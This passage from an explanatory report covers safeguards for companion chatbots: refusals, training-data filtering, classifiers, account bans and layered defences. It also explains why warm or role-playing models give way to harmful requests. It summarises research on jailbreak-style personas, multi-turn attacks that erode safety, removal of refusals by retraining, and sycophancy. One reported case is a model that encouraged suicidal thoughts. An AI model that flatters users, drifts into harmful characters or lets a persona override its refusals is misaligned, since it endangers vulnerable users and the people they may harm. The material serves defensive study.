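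There seems to be no published study of what happened to these teenagers afterwards. Character.AI could report how many left, how many passed as adults and whether messages about self-harm rose as the deadline approached. Fewer minors on its service would not show that the ban worked, because teenagers can take the same conversations to a general-purpose assistant or an app with weaker safeguards. Researchers would need to follow the teenagers themselves and compare them with similar users of an app that made no change.

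## Refusing help with weapons and cybercrime

Some users will ask a companion for information that could help them hurt other people. Most people who ask about poisons, explosives or hacking have harmless reasons, such as a chemistry exam, a crime novel or a job in computer security, but a chatbot usually can't check a user's reasons. The developer has to decide which answers are too dangerous to give to anyone, then build safeguards that withhold those answers without making the product useless to everybody else.

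### Where to draw the line

Much dangerous information is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends. An account of how a virus spreads can help a nurse or a terrorist. Developers used to train models to look mainly at the request and refuse if the user seemed to want help with wrongdoing. This approach can be unreliable. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that OpenAI's o3 model refused one request but fully answered another that sought the same information in more neutral words.

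OpenAI now trains its models to judge the answer instead. An answer fails if it provides "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. Detailed procedures and troubleshooting usually fail and a general overview usually passes, so a model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. If the user says he wants to hurt someone, the model should refuse even the overview.

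A companion chatbot often has more evidence of its user's intentions than an assistant answering a stranger. A question about sedatives is more worrying from a user who has spent a month describing how much he hates his brother-in-law than from one who sleeps badly. A companion with a memory should take those earlier conversations into account, as it should for a suicidal user.

The worse the possible outcome, the less risk a developer can accept. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask a certain question means to kill, and that a full answer raises that person's chance of success by one in 1,000. The developer can then expect one death for every 20 million answers if success would kill five people, and one for every hundred answers if it would kill a million. The numbers are invented, but they show why developers withhold detailed help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from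 everyone, including honest scientists. With ordinary weapons such as hunting rifles, it makes more sense to answer most questions and refuse when the user shows signs of ill intent.

A chatbot's decision to answer should depend on how much the answer adds to what the user could find in a few evenings with a search engine, rather than on whether the information is already public. A model that repeats a fact from an encyclopaedia gives an attacker almost nothing. But the useful facts may be scattered across hundreds of papers, some of them wrong, and a model that gathers them or explains why an attempt failed can give help that the user would not get from a library.

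Computer security is harder still, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Someone hired to break into a company's network to test it (penetration testing, or red-teaming) needs the same help as a criminal. The difference is the owner's permission, which a chatbot can't verify. Refusing all such requests would also weaken defenders. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A workable compromise is to let the model explain flaws and repair the user's code, but not build finished tools for attacking other people's systems. Even this distinction is unclear, since a program that proves to an owner that a flaw exists can often exploit the same flaw elsewhere.

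### Removing dangerous material from the training data

The earliest safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several small language models from scratch, some without documents related to biological weapons. They checked the documents against a list of suspicious words, which cleared about 92% for use. In the more selective version of the filter, a small classifier was then used to select which of the remaining documents in the final stage of training to discard. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

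The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological weapons, but the researchers saw no decline on unrelated subjects. The filter also removed some harmless biology material. In the final stage of training, the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, but the classifier classified nearly half of these as safe, which reduced the share removed to 5%.

This safeguard is especially valuable for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. Earlier protections usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, each of which adjusts the model's parameters slightly. The filtered models still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the forbidden subjects. But they could use such knowledge when someone supplied it in the conversation, and no defence in the study withstood every combination of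 attacks. The models were also far smaller than those behind today's popular chatbots, and the tests measured knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through a project.

Filtering seems less effective against hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from an open-weight model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. A likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have, whereas making a pathogen depends more on specialised facts. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the figures. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says it is unusual for a product launch to include such a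 frank account of measuring and reducing the danger before releasing the weights.

### Training refusals and safe partial answers

Most developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They show it examples of good replies to such requests, then reward it for producing similar ones. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, so refusal fails if the model doesn't recognise the danger or if someone retrains it to comply. Giving a model a persona can also make it more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

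Yuan and colleagues changed the reward so that GPT-5 would look for the most useful reply it could safely give. For each reply to a safety-related request, a scoring model rates safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

Complete instructions for making a weapon might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and so earn 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earn 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests something safe might earn 0.6. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full, give only general guidance on some doubtful ones, and refuse the rest with a reason and an alternative.

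The researchers tested this on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also a better model in other ways, so some of the gain may not have come from the new reward. In a fairer comparison, between two models that differed only in their safety training, the new method made replies to dual-use requests safer. Safety stayed about the same elsewhere, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts.

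GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also less serious. Among the unsafe replies to 620 requests related to biological dangers, 42.7% of o3's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Human reviewers, using their own judgement on a separate set of requests about illegal behaviour, rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

Partial answers carry a risk that refusals don't, because even general guidance gives the user some help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and safe alternatives. This may suit companion chatbots better. If a user is furious with his landlord and asks how to start a fire, an overview of arson would do him no good, but he may well want to keep talking about the landlord.

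### Checking messages and replies with classifiers

A safety classifier checks the conversation separately from the main model, so it can stop a dangerous reply even after that model has failed to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models then generate many example conversations from this list, and the classifier learns from them to tell the two kinds apart. When a new danger appears, staff can amend the list and generate new examples. In the first version, one classifier read the user's message while another read the reply as the model wrote it and could stop the reply partway.

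That version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It could also miss harmful replies that look harmless when read without the request, so the researchers trained a classifier to read both together. To reduce computation, they added a quick check that examines every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to this slower, more accurate classifier. In the final system, the quick check is a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation.

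The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Some of those flags must have been correct, so the system would wrongly block fewer than one exchange in 2,000. It used less than a fortieth of the computing power that the researchers' single classifier had needed to check every exchange.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system, but none found a single method that made the model answer all eight dangerous test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts working outside the main testing programme had defeated an earlier two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers who succeed may also get less useful answers. Two attacks that worked on the oldest version damaged the main model's reasoning, reducing its score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3% respectively.

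These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operator can't assume that they will stop a chatbot from helping a user plan a stabbing, so ordinary violent attacks need separate tests.

Safeguards can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic took this approach with some requests when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A biologist whose legitimate question is flagged by mistake then gets a less expert answer rather than no answer. This is only safe if the weaker model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help, or has good safeguards of its own.

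### Watching accounts and banning users

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, and classifiers check one at a time. Developers therefore look for suspicious patterns in an account's activity, and investigators review the worst cases. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned from them to improve its classifiers. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI tools to carry out an attack, rather than for their technical skill.

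The number of bans doesn't measure how many attackers Anthropic missed, or how many of those 832 users opened another account. Monitoring also reduces every user's privacy, especially on a companion app. An operator can limit this loss by having software search conversations first and staff read only the ones it flags. Reporting a banned user to the police is a separate decision.

### Restricting access to vetted users

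Developers can limit the most dangerous abilities to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could also filter dual-use facts out of a model and keep them in a separate database, which only trusted users could connect to it.

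Vetting helps most in computer security and biology, where many legitimate users need dangerous information. But it favours large organisations over independent researchers, and a criminal can steal or buy a vetted user's account. Companion apps hardly need vetting, since few people want laboratory advice from them and operators can leave such abilities out.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose a model's refusals miss 5% of dangerous requests and a classifier also misses 5%. If their failures are independent, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those requests. But a request that disguises its purpose well enough to get past one may well get past the other. If each layer misses a share p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is p² + ρ × p × (1 − p). With a modest correlation of 0.3, this is about 1.7%, almost seven times as much as with independent failures.

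The second layer also brings its own false alarms. The table assumes that each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests.

| Arrangement | Dangerous requests that get through, per 10,000 | Harmless requests wrongly blocked, per million |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 500 | 10,000 |
| Two layers, either can block, independent errors | 25 | 19,900 |
| Two layers, either can block, errors correlated at 0.3 | about 170 | about 17,000 |
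| Two layers, either can block, identical errors | 500 | 10,000 |
| Two layers, both must agree to block, independent errors | 975 | 100 |

The last row explains the design of Anthropic's two-stage classifier. The system blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it, so it rarely blocks honest users, but a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in an early version by making the first stage very sensitive. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which allowed nearly all of it.

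Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably share many weaknesses, but even if a disguised request gets past both, a model that never learned a dangerous fact can't reveal it from memory. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier detected somewhat different signs of danger, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

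An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.25% chance of success, someone who makes 400 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Account bans therefore matter even when the other layers look almost perfect, because they limit how often one person can try.

### How much models help novices with biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks modelled on the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use both the internet and leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the internet.

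Four of the 77 people with models completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no model. With so few successes, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. At almost every intermediate step, more people in the model group succeeded. When the researchers combined all the results, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced success, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

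The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models helped much more with biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had plenty of time, so this doesn't show that a novice with a model knows more than a virologist. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tests. But the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, which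 suggests that people who learn to use them better could gain more.

In the same study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Some of that information may have been harmless enough for the developers to allow. But if the safeguards rarely hindered novices working through questions about dangerous pathogens, they probably would not have stopped a patient attacker from learning the theory.

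The two studies are consistent if models are much better at explaining biology than at teaching someone to do laboratory work. In mid-2025, a model gave beginners in the laboratory little measurable advantage, which is a fair reason for scepticism about misuse. But both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Developers who couldn't rule out their models giving serious help were right to add safeguards before the evidence was complete, because being wrong could have led to an outbreak.

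### AI-assisted cybercrime in late 2026

Evidence of AI's use in computer crime comes from real attacks. In late September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were releasing fixes at a record rate but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were running automated tools written for authorised security testing on cheap open-weight models, or on commercial models through illegal resellers.

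The FBI warned about one of these tools, ARTEX, in November. The warning, which appears in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes people with little technical expertise attacking several targets at once. Attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and some intrusions gained privileged access to a system in under three hours. The original developer withdrew the tool in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

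On 5 December the FBI followed this with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence", the American government's new term for AI. It described a wider shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" on government, law enforcement and other critical services. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the attackers.

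Britain's NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The FBI instead stressed how little skill an attacker now needs. Both can be right, since a tool that gives an experienced criminal no new abilities may still save him weeks of work and let a beginner attempt attacks he could not before.

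Fraud is more common, and it relies on winning someone's trust, which companions do well. The FBI attributed $893 million of reported losses in 2025 to AI-driven scams, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains that the true share may be higher because many victims can't tell that a criminal used AI.

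### Whether refusals only inconvenience the honest

Critics argue that refusals stop the wrong people, because a nurse or novelist gives up when a chatbot declines, while a determined criminal switches to another model. If so, refusals annoy thousands of honest users without protecting anyone.

This objection is strong in computer crime. A refusal by ChatGPT or Claude doesn't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, and the NCSC's account shows that attackers already do this. Others bought access to commercial models through illegal resellers, which suggests that those models were still useful to them and that some attackers couldn't or wouldn't use them openly. They may also have just wanted a lower price. Fixing the weakness that an attacker would exploit is often better protection against these attacks than refusal.

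The objection is less convincing for biological weapons. An attacker needs many correct answers over a long period, so a safeguard that blocks some of them and gets the attacker banned can seriously disrupt the project. Switching to an open-weight model may mean getting worse advice. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, and even that delay gives governments and vaccine makers time to prepare.

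The effect of a refusal also depends on who is asking. Someone who confides in a companion late at night, drunk and furious with his former wife, is unlikely to compare language models as a professional criminal might. He may ask the chatbot that is already open and go no further if it declines and keeps him talking. Barriers on bridges prevent some suicides even though other methods exist, because many people in a crisis don't look for another method. Nobody has measured whether the same is true of violence that a person discusses with a chatbot, but a refusal does so little harm in that situation that the operator doesn't need much evidence to justify it.

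Some safeguards hinder honest users much more than others. Anthropic's final classifier system would interrupt fewer than one harmless exchange in 2,000, and partial answers let a model help with much of what it once refused. A filter that blocks every mention of poison would fail both a novelist and a parent whose toddler has swallowed something. The burden on honest users is a good reason to build precise safeguards and measure their mistakes, but a weak reason to remove them.

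### Which safeguards reach a companion app

When a companion app is built on another company's model, the layers that protect it depend mainly on whether the operator rents access to the model or runs an open-weight model itself.

| Safeguard | Operator rents access from the developer | Operator runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Reaches the app | Reaches the app, and is the hardest layer to undo |
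| Refusals and partial answers | Reach the app, though the persona may weaken them | Reach the app unless somebody has trained them out |
| Classifiers | The developer can run them on every exchange, and the operator can add its own | Absent unless the operator installs them |
| Account monitoring | The developer sees the operator's account but may not know which user wrote a message | Only the operator can do it |
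| Vetted access | The developer can check the operator, but not usually its users | None, once the model is public |

When a companion app rents access to a developer's model, the developer may not be able to tell the app's users apart. It may then have to choose between tolerating a dangerous user and cutting off the whole app. The app's operator can avoid this by giving each user a random code and attaching it to their messages, so that the developer can report or block one person without learning their name. The operator should also ask which of the developer's classifiers cover rented access, rather than assume the app has the same protection as the developer's own chatbot.

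Some operators of open-weight models will want to allow sexual role-play and will choose a version with its refusals removed. That version may also have lost its refusals about weapons, which the operator never meant to give up and may not think to test. Adding a classifier for violence and weapons would restore some protection without affecting romantic role-play, but a user who runs the model at home can leave it out.

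Filtered training data would still protect the public in that case, so the decision whether to filter is especially important before a developer releases the weights. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people who want to misuse the model have little reason to switch to it.

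## Why friendly, role-playing models give way more easily

The operator of a companion chatbot wants it to please its user, stay in character and remember what it has heard. But to be safe, it sometimes has to break character and disappoint the user, judging a request as it would a stranger's. Suppose a man has spent weeks telling a companion that plays his devoted girlfriend how his business partner cheated him, and then asks how to get into the partner's email. Staying in character would mean taking his side. Several parts of the product push the model toward doing so, and researchers have studied most of them separately.

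### Training on users' approval

People often give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so a model tuned on those ratings learns to agree. This is the main origin of sycophancy. Developers usually combine approval with other rewards, such as accuracy and safety, and a small change in the mixture can turn an honest model into a flattering one. As an invented example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply earns more reward if approval has less than a third of the total weight, and the flattering reply earns more if approval has over a third.

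Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its prepared tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users.

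The update reached everyone on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had gone wrong by relying on users' approval, both in training the model and in deciding to release it. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users like the new model.

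Chatbots had been growing friendlier since 2023. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour across 100 models rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale (margin of error 0.69 to 1.21). They used only one reply to each prompt, so the finding describes how models open a conversation better than how they behave after a month. When the researchers made a single model friendlier, using the steering method from their human trial, its sycophancy score also rose, from 36.9% at the coldest setting they tested to 88.6% at the warmest.

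That doesn't prove that newer commercial models flatter more, because a developer can make a model friendlier while also training it to disagree. In Moore and colleagues' tests on delusional conversations, for example, GPT-5.4 endorsed false beliefs and claimed sentience far less than GPT-4o did. But a developer that makes a model friendlier should assume it will also become more sycophantic unless tests show otherwise.

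### Training for warmth

The best evidence that training a chatbot to be warm changes more than its tone comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), first released in 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations. The rewrites added empathy, reassurance and an informal "we", but GPT-4o was told to leave every fact unchanged. The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself.

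The researchers tested each model before and after warmth training on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warmer one may present it as an interesting possibility.

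Training that doesn't aim for warmth can also damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which points to warmth as the cause. Warm replies were also shorter, but that explained little of the difference. Instructing a model to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects, so an operator that writes a persona without retraining the model can't assume it has avoided the problem.

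The study used factual questions, but people mostly bring companion chatbots problems that have no answer to look up. Ibrahim and colleagues call their approach conservative because intimate conversations might reduce honesty further. But they also note that commercial developers may balance warmth and accuracy better than this simple training did.

On a standard set of harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as the originals. But in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four smaller models on a widely used collection of empathetic conversations, and three of them then complied with harmful requests more often. In one, the rate rose from 40% to 75%.

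The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in their training data, so their models still trained on examples of declining, worded more kindly. Cheung and Yang also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) 20 times as high as the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open-weight models. When Cheung and Yang rewrote replies using the earlier study's procedure, compliance still rose in two of their four models. Warmth training can apparently leave refusals intact, but a small operator that tunes a small model on affectionate chat has good reason to check that it did.

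### Training for a role

Role-play can lead a model to comply with a harmful request because its character would. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B, each to play one character. The original model refused 98.46% of harmful requests, while the 95 versions refused 74.78% on average, so the share not refused rose from about one in 65 to one in four. Refusal rates fell further for more villainous characters, but models playing pleasant characters could be unsafe too. In the paper's illustration, a model playing Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, uses his playful tone to justify a harmful act.

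The drop in refusals depended on the starting model. In a comparison using ten characters, ordinary role-play training lowered the average refusal rate by 22 percentage points in Llama 3, 13 in Qwen2.5 and 7 in Gemma 2. These are small models from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current commercial companion would give way. But they show that two operators who train the same character in the same way can end up with very different risks if they start from different models.

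Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models personas that other researchers had designed to draw out harmful answers. The models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. Ordinary companion personas aren't designed to draw out harmful answers, so these rates are closer to a worst case.

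Lu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played hundreds of characters, and again while it answered as itself. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how far the model has moved from its usual character. When they assigned one model a role and then asked it something harmful, its answers tended to be more harmful the further the role was from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the model was more dangerous as a demon than as an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the assistant's character seems to make harmful traits possible, and the new character's traits then matter a great deal.

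### Long conversations

According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's example was a chatbot that gives a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later offers an answer that breaks its own rules.

One likely reason is that a model continues the text in front of it. After a month of conversation, a page of safety instructions may be followed by hundreds of pages of affection, jokes and agreement, including the model's own replies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), simulated users pursued harmful aims, and safe replies fell to roughly 45% within about 11 turns. The paper suggests that a model which has begun to go along with a harmful aim becomes more likely to continue.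 Its replies stayed less safe even after the users' messages began to look milder. The researchers caution that a mild message can still pursue the same aim indirectly, so the model's earlier replies may not be the whole cause.

A model can drift from its usual character without anyone attacking it. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models they tested stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's own nature. Companion chatbots often have both of these kinds of conversation. In one case, Llama drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and encouraged suicidal thoughts.

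The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, but was a poor predictor of how far the model moved from one reply to the next. This suggests that drift doesn't simply build up as a conversation gets longer, and that a practical question might bring a model back to its usual character. Long conversations may still be riskier, because users reveal more as they go on, so the messages that cause drift may be more common later.

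OpenAI has since reported progress, both with newer models and with the "safety summaries" it described in May 2026. It found that safe replies in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% for harm to others. One possible reason is that a threat to someone else is easier to mistake for anger or fiction.

### Memory that carries a story forward

A companion's memory can carry a mistake into later conversations. Suppose a user tells his companion that his neighbour is poisoning his dog. The companion sympathises, and the software that summarises the day writes "the neighbour is poisoning the user's dog". The next morning, that sentence is in the model's instructions, with nothing to show that the only evidence was the user's suspicion. If he then asks how to make the neighbour stop, the model treats the poisoning as fact. A summary can also record a violent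 fantasy without noting that it began as a game.

There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the others. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier conversations makes it harder to keep safety measures consistent. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot a memory made little difference to most outcomes, but the researchers measured users' feelings and health, not whether errors persisted from day to day.

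An operator can easily reduce the risk by recording where each memory came from. "The user suspects his neighbour, and has no proof" is hardly longer than a note that states the suspicion as fact, and it lets the model treat the suspicion as unproven. Stories also need a label, so that the model doesn't later mistake a murder plotted by two characters for the user's own plan, or a real plan for a story.

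### Evidence that warmth and firmness can coexist

Good therapists and good friends can say no kindly, so warmth and refusal don't inevitably conflict in people. Developers need to know whether a model can learn to combine them from the available text. Cheung and Yang argue that models link warmth to compliance because the two usually appear together in training conversations. Most users in those conversations are pleasant and make reasonable requests, so warm replies nearly always agree to them.

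They tested this by training the same four models on conversations with disagreeable users, who were sceptical, blunt or hard to influence. The conversations contained no labels marking harmful content. The table shows how often each model complied when given 300 harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary empathetic conversations | After conversations with disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
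| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 75% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 37% | 59% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 90% | 51% |

These sets of conversations differed in more than the users' manners, so for a closer comparison the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite one set. Making only the users disagreeable recovered much of the lost safety but left two of the models colder than before training. Also rewriting the replies to be warm and to calm the user down left all four models warmer and safer than before training. General knowledge fell slightly, by 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

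The result is encouraging but less solid than it looks. The largest gain was in a Llama model that had refused almost nothing before, and for Qwen the advantage over ordinary warmth training could have been chance. The scoring software counted a reply as harmful if it lacked typical refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so it could misjudge a safe answer worded differently. In the paper's example of a warm refusal, the model responds to a request about torture by apologising, asking what the user means and offering to help once he explains, which only postpones the decision about whether to help. The main tests also used single messages, while a companion's user can return to the subject repeatedly.

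Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that kindness itself is the problem. It also suggests that the friendliest chat logs are poor training data for a companion chatbot, because they contain so few cases where a friend had to object.

### Building a character that keeps its limits

Developers can train a stable character into the model instead of describing it in written instructions. Kirk and colleagues tested how well each method holds when a user asks the chatbot mid-conversation to change its manner. On a ten-point scale of friendliness, models following written instructions moved by about four points, while the model with the steering vector moved by less than a quarter of a point. Operators can use the same stability to make honesty and refusal part of the character, but they should leave some traits adjustable so that a user can, for example, get a companion to stop flirting.

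Role-play training can also protect refusals directly. Zhao and colleagues' method, SaRFT, first looks for training examples that would do damage. It compares how likely the model is to produce a reply y to a message x under different instructions:

s(role) = log [P(y given x, when told to play the character) / P(y given x, with no instructions)]

s(unsafe) = log [P(y given x, when also told to be unsafe) / P(y given x, with no instructions)]

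If the second score is higher, the example fits an unsafe character better than it fits the role. The model still learns from it, but training penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on that example. Because the scores depend on the character, this penalty applies to more examples for a villain than for a panda.

Ordinary role-play training lowered Llama 3's average refusal rate from 95% to 73%. With the method, the rate was 87%, with no loss in role-play quality. Even then, the model resisted deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards less well than it had before role-play training.

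Lu and colleagues instead intervene while the model is writing. Their "activation capping" sets a floor under the model's position on the Assistant Axis. If h is the internal activity at some layer of the model, v the direction of the axis and τ the floor, the software replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the position h·v is below the floor τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise, the last term is zero and nothing changes. In two models, this cut harmful replies to the hostile personas by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

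This is harder to do with a companion, because its operator wants it to be somebody other than the standard assistant. A floor high enough to prevent harm might also make Luna sound like a help desk. An operator could try measuring the axis from Luna's best conversations and keeping the model close to those, but it would need to test whether this protects users equally well. It would also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model normally don't have.

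Better rewards would deal with the problem earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Kirk and colleagues' results support judging replies by their long-term benefit, because single-session ratings overstated how much people would keep enjoying a relationship-seeking chatbot. But if a user is less lonely after a month, nobody can tell which of several hundred replies helped, and the effects are so small that a fair comparison needs thousands of people. Long-term outcomes are therefore more practical for choosing between two versions of a persona. For everyday tuning, a developer could ask trained reviewers to read whole conversations and judge whether the companion served the user well, including when it annoyed them.

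The last method is to check each reply against the whole conversation before the user sees it, since some dangers become apparent only over many messages, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes. The obstacle is the amount of computation this takes. A checker that rereads the whole conversation before each of n replies has to read about n²/2 exchanges, or half a million when n is 1,000. Reusing earlier computation or summarizing earlier messages reduces this work, but a summary may leave out a crucial remark.

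The checker should not play the character. If it is given Luna's instructions, it may approve a reply because Luna would say it. If it is given only the conversation and the safety rules, it can judge whether a stranger reading the transcript would think the reply dangerous. If so, Luna can still tell the man that she won't help him get into his partner's email, and ask what he was hoping to find there.

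## Testing a companion before and after release

To check whether a companion stays within the limits its operator set, testers have one language model play the user in thousands of conversations and another label the failures in the transcripts. Reading only a few conversations would miss many failures, because they are rare or come late, and waiting for complaints would leave users to discover them. The measured failure rate depends heavily on how testers set up each step.

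### Listing the harms and inventing users

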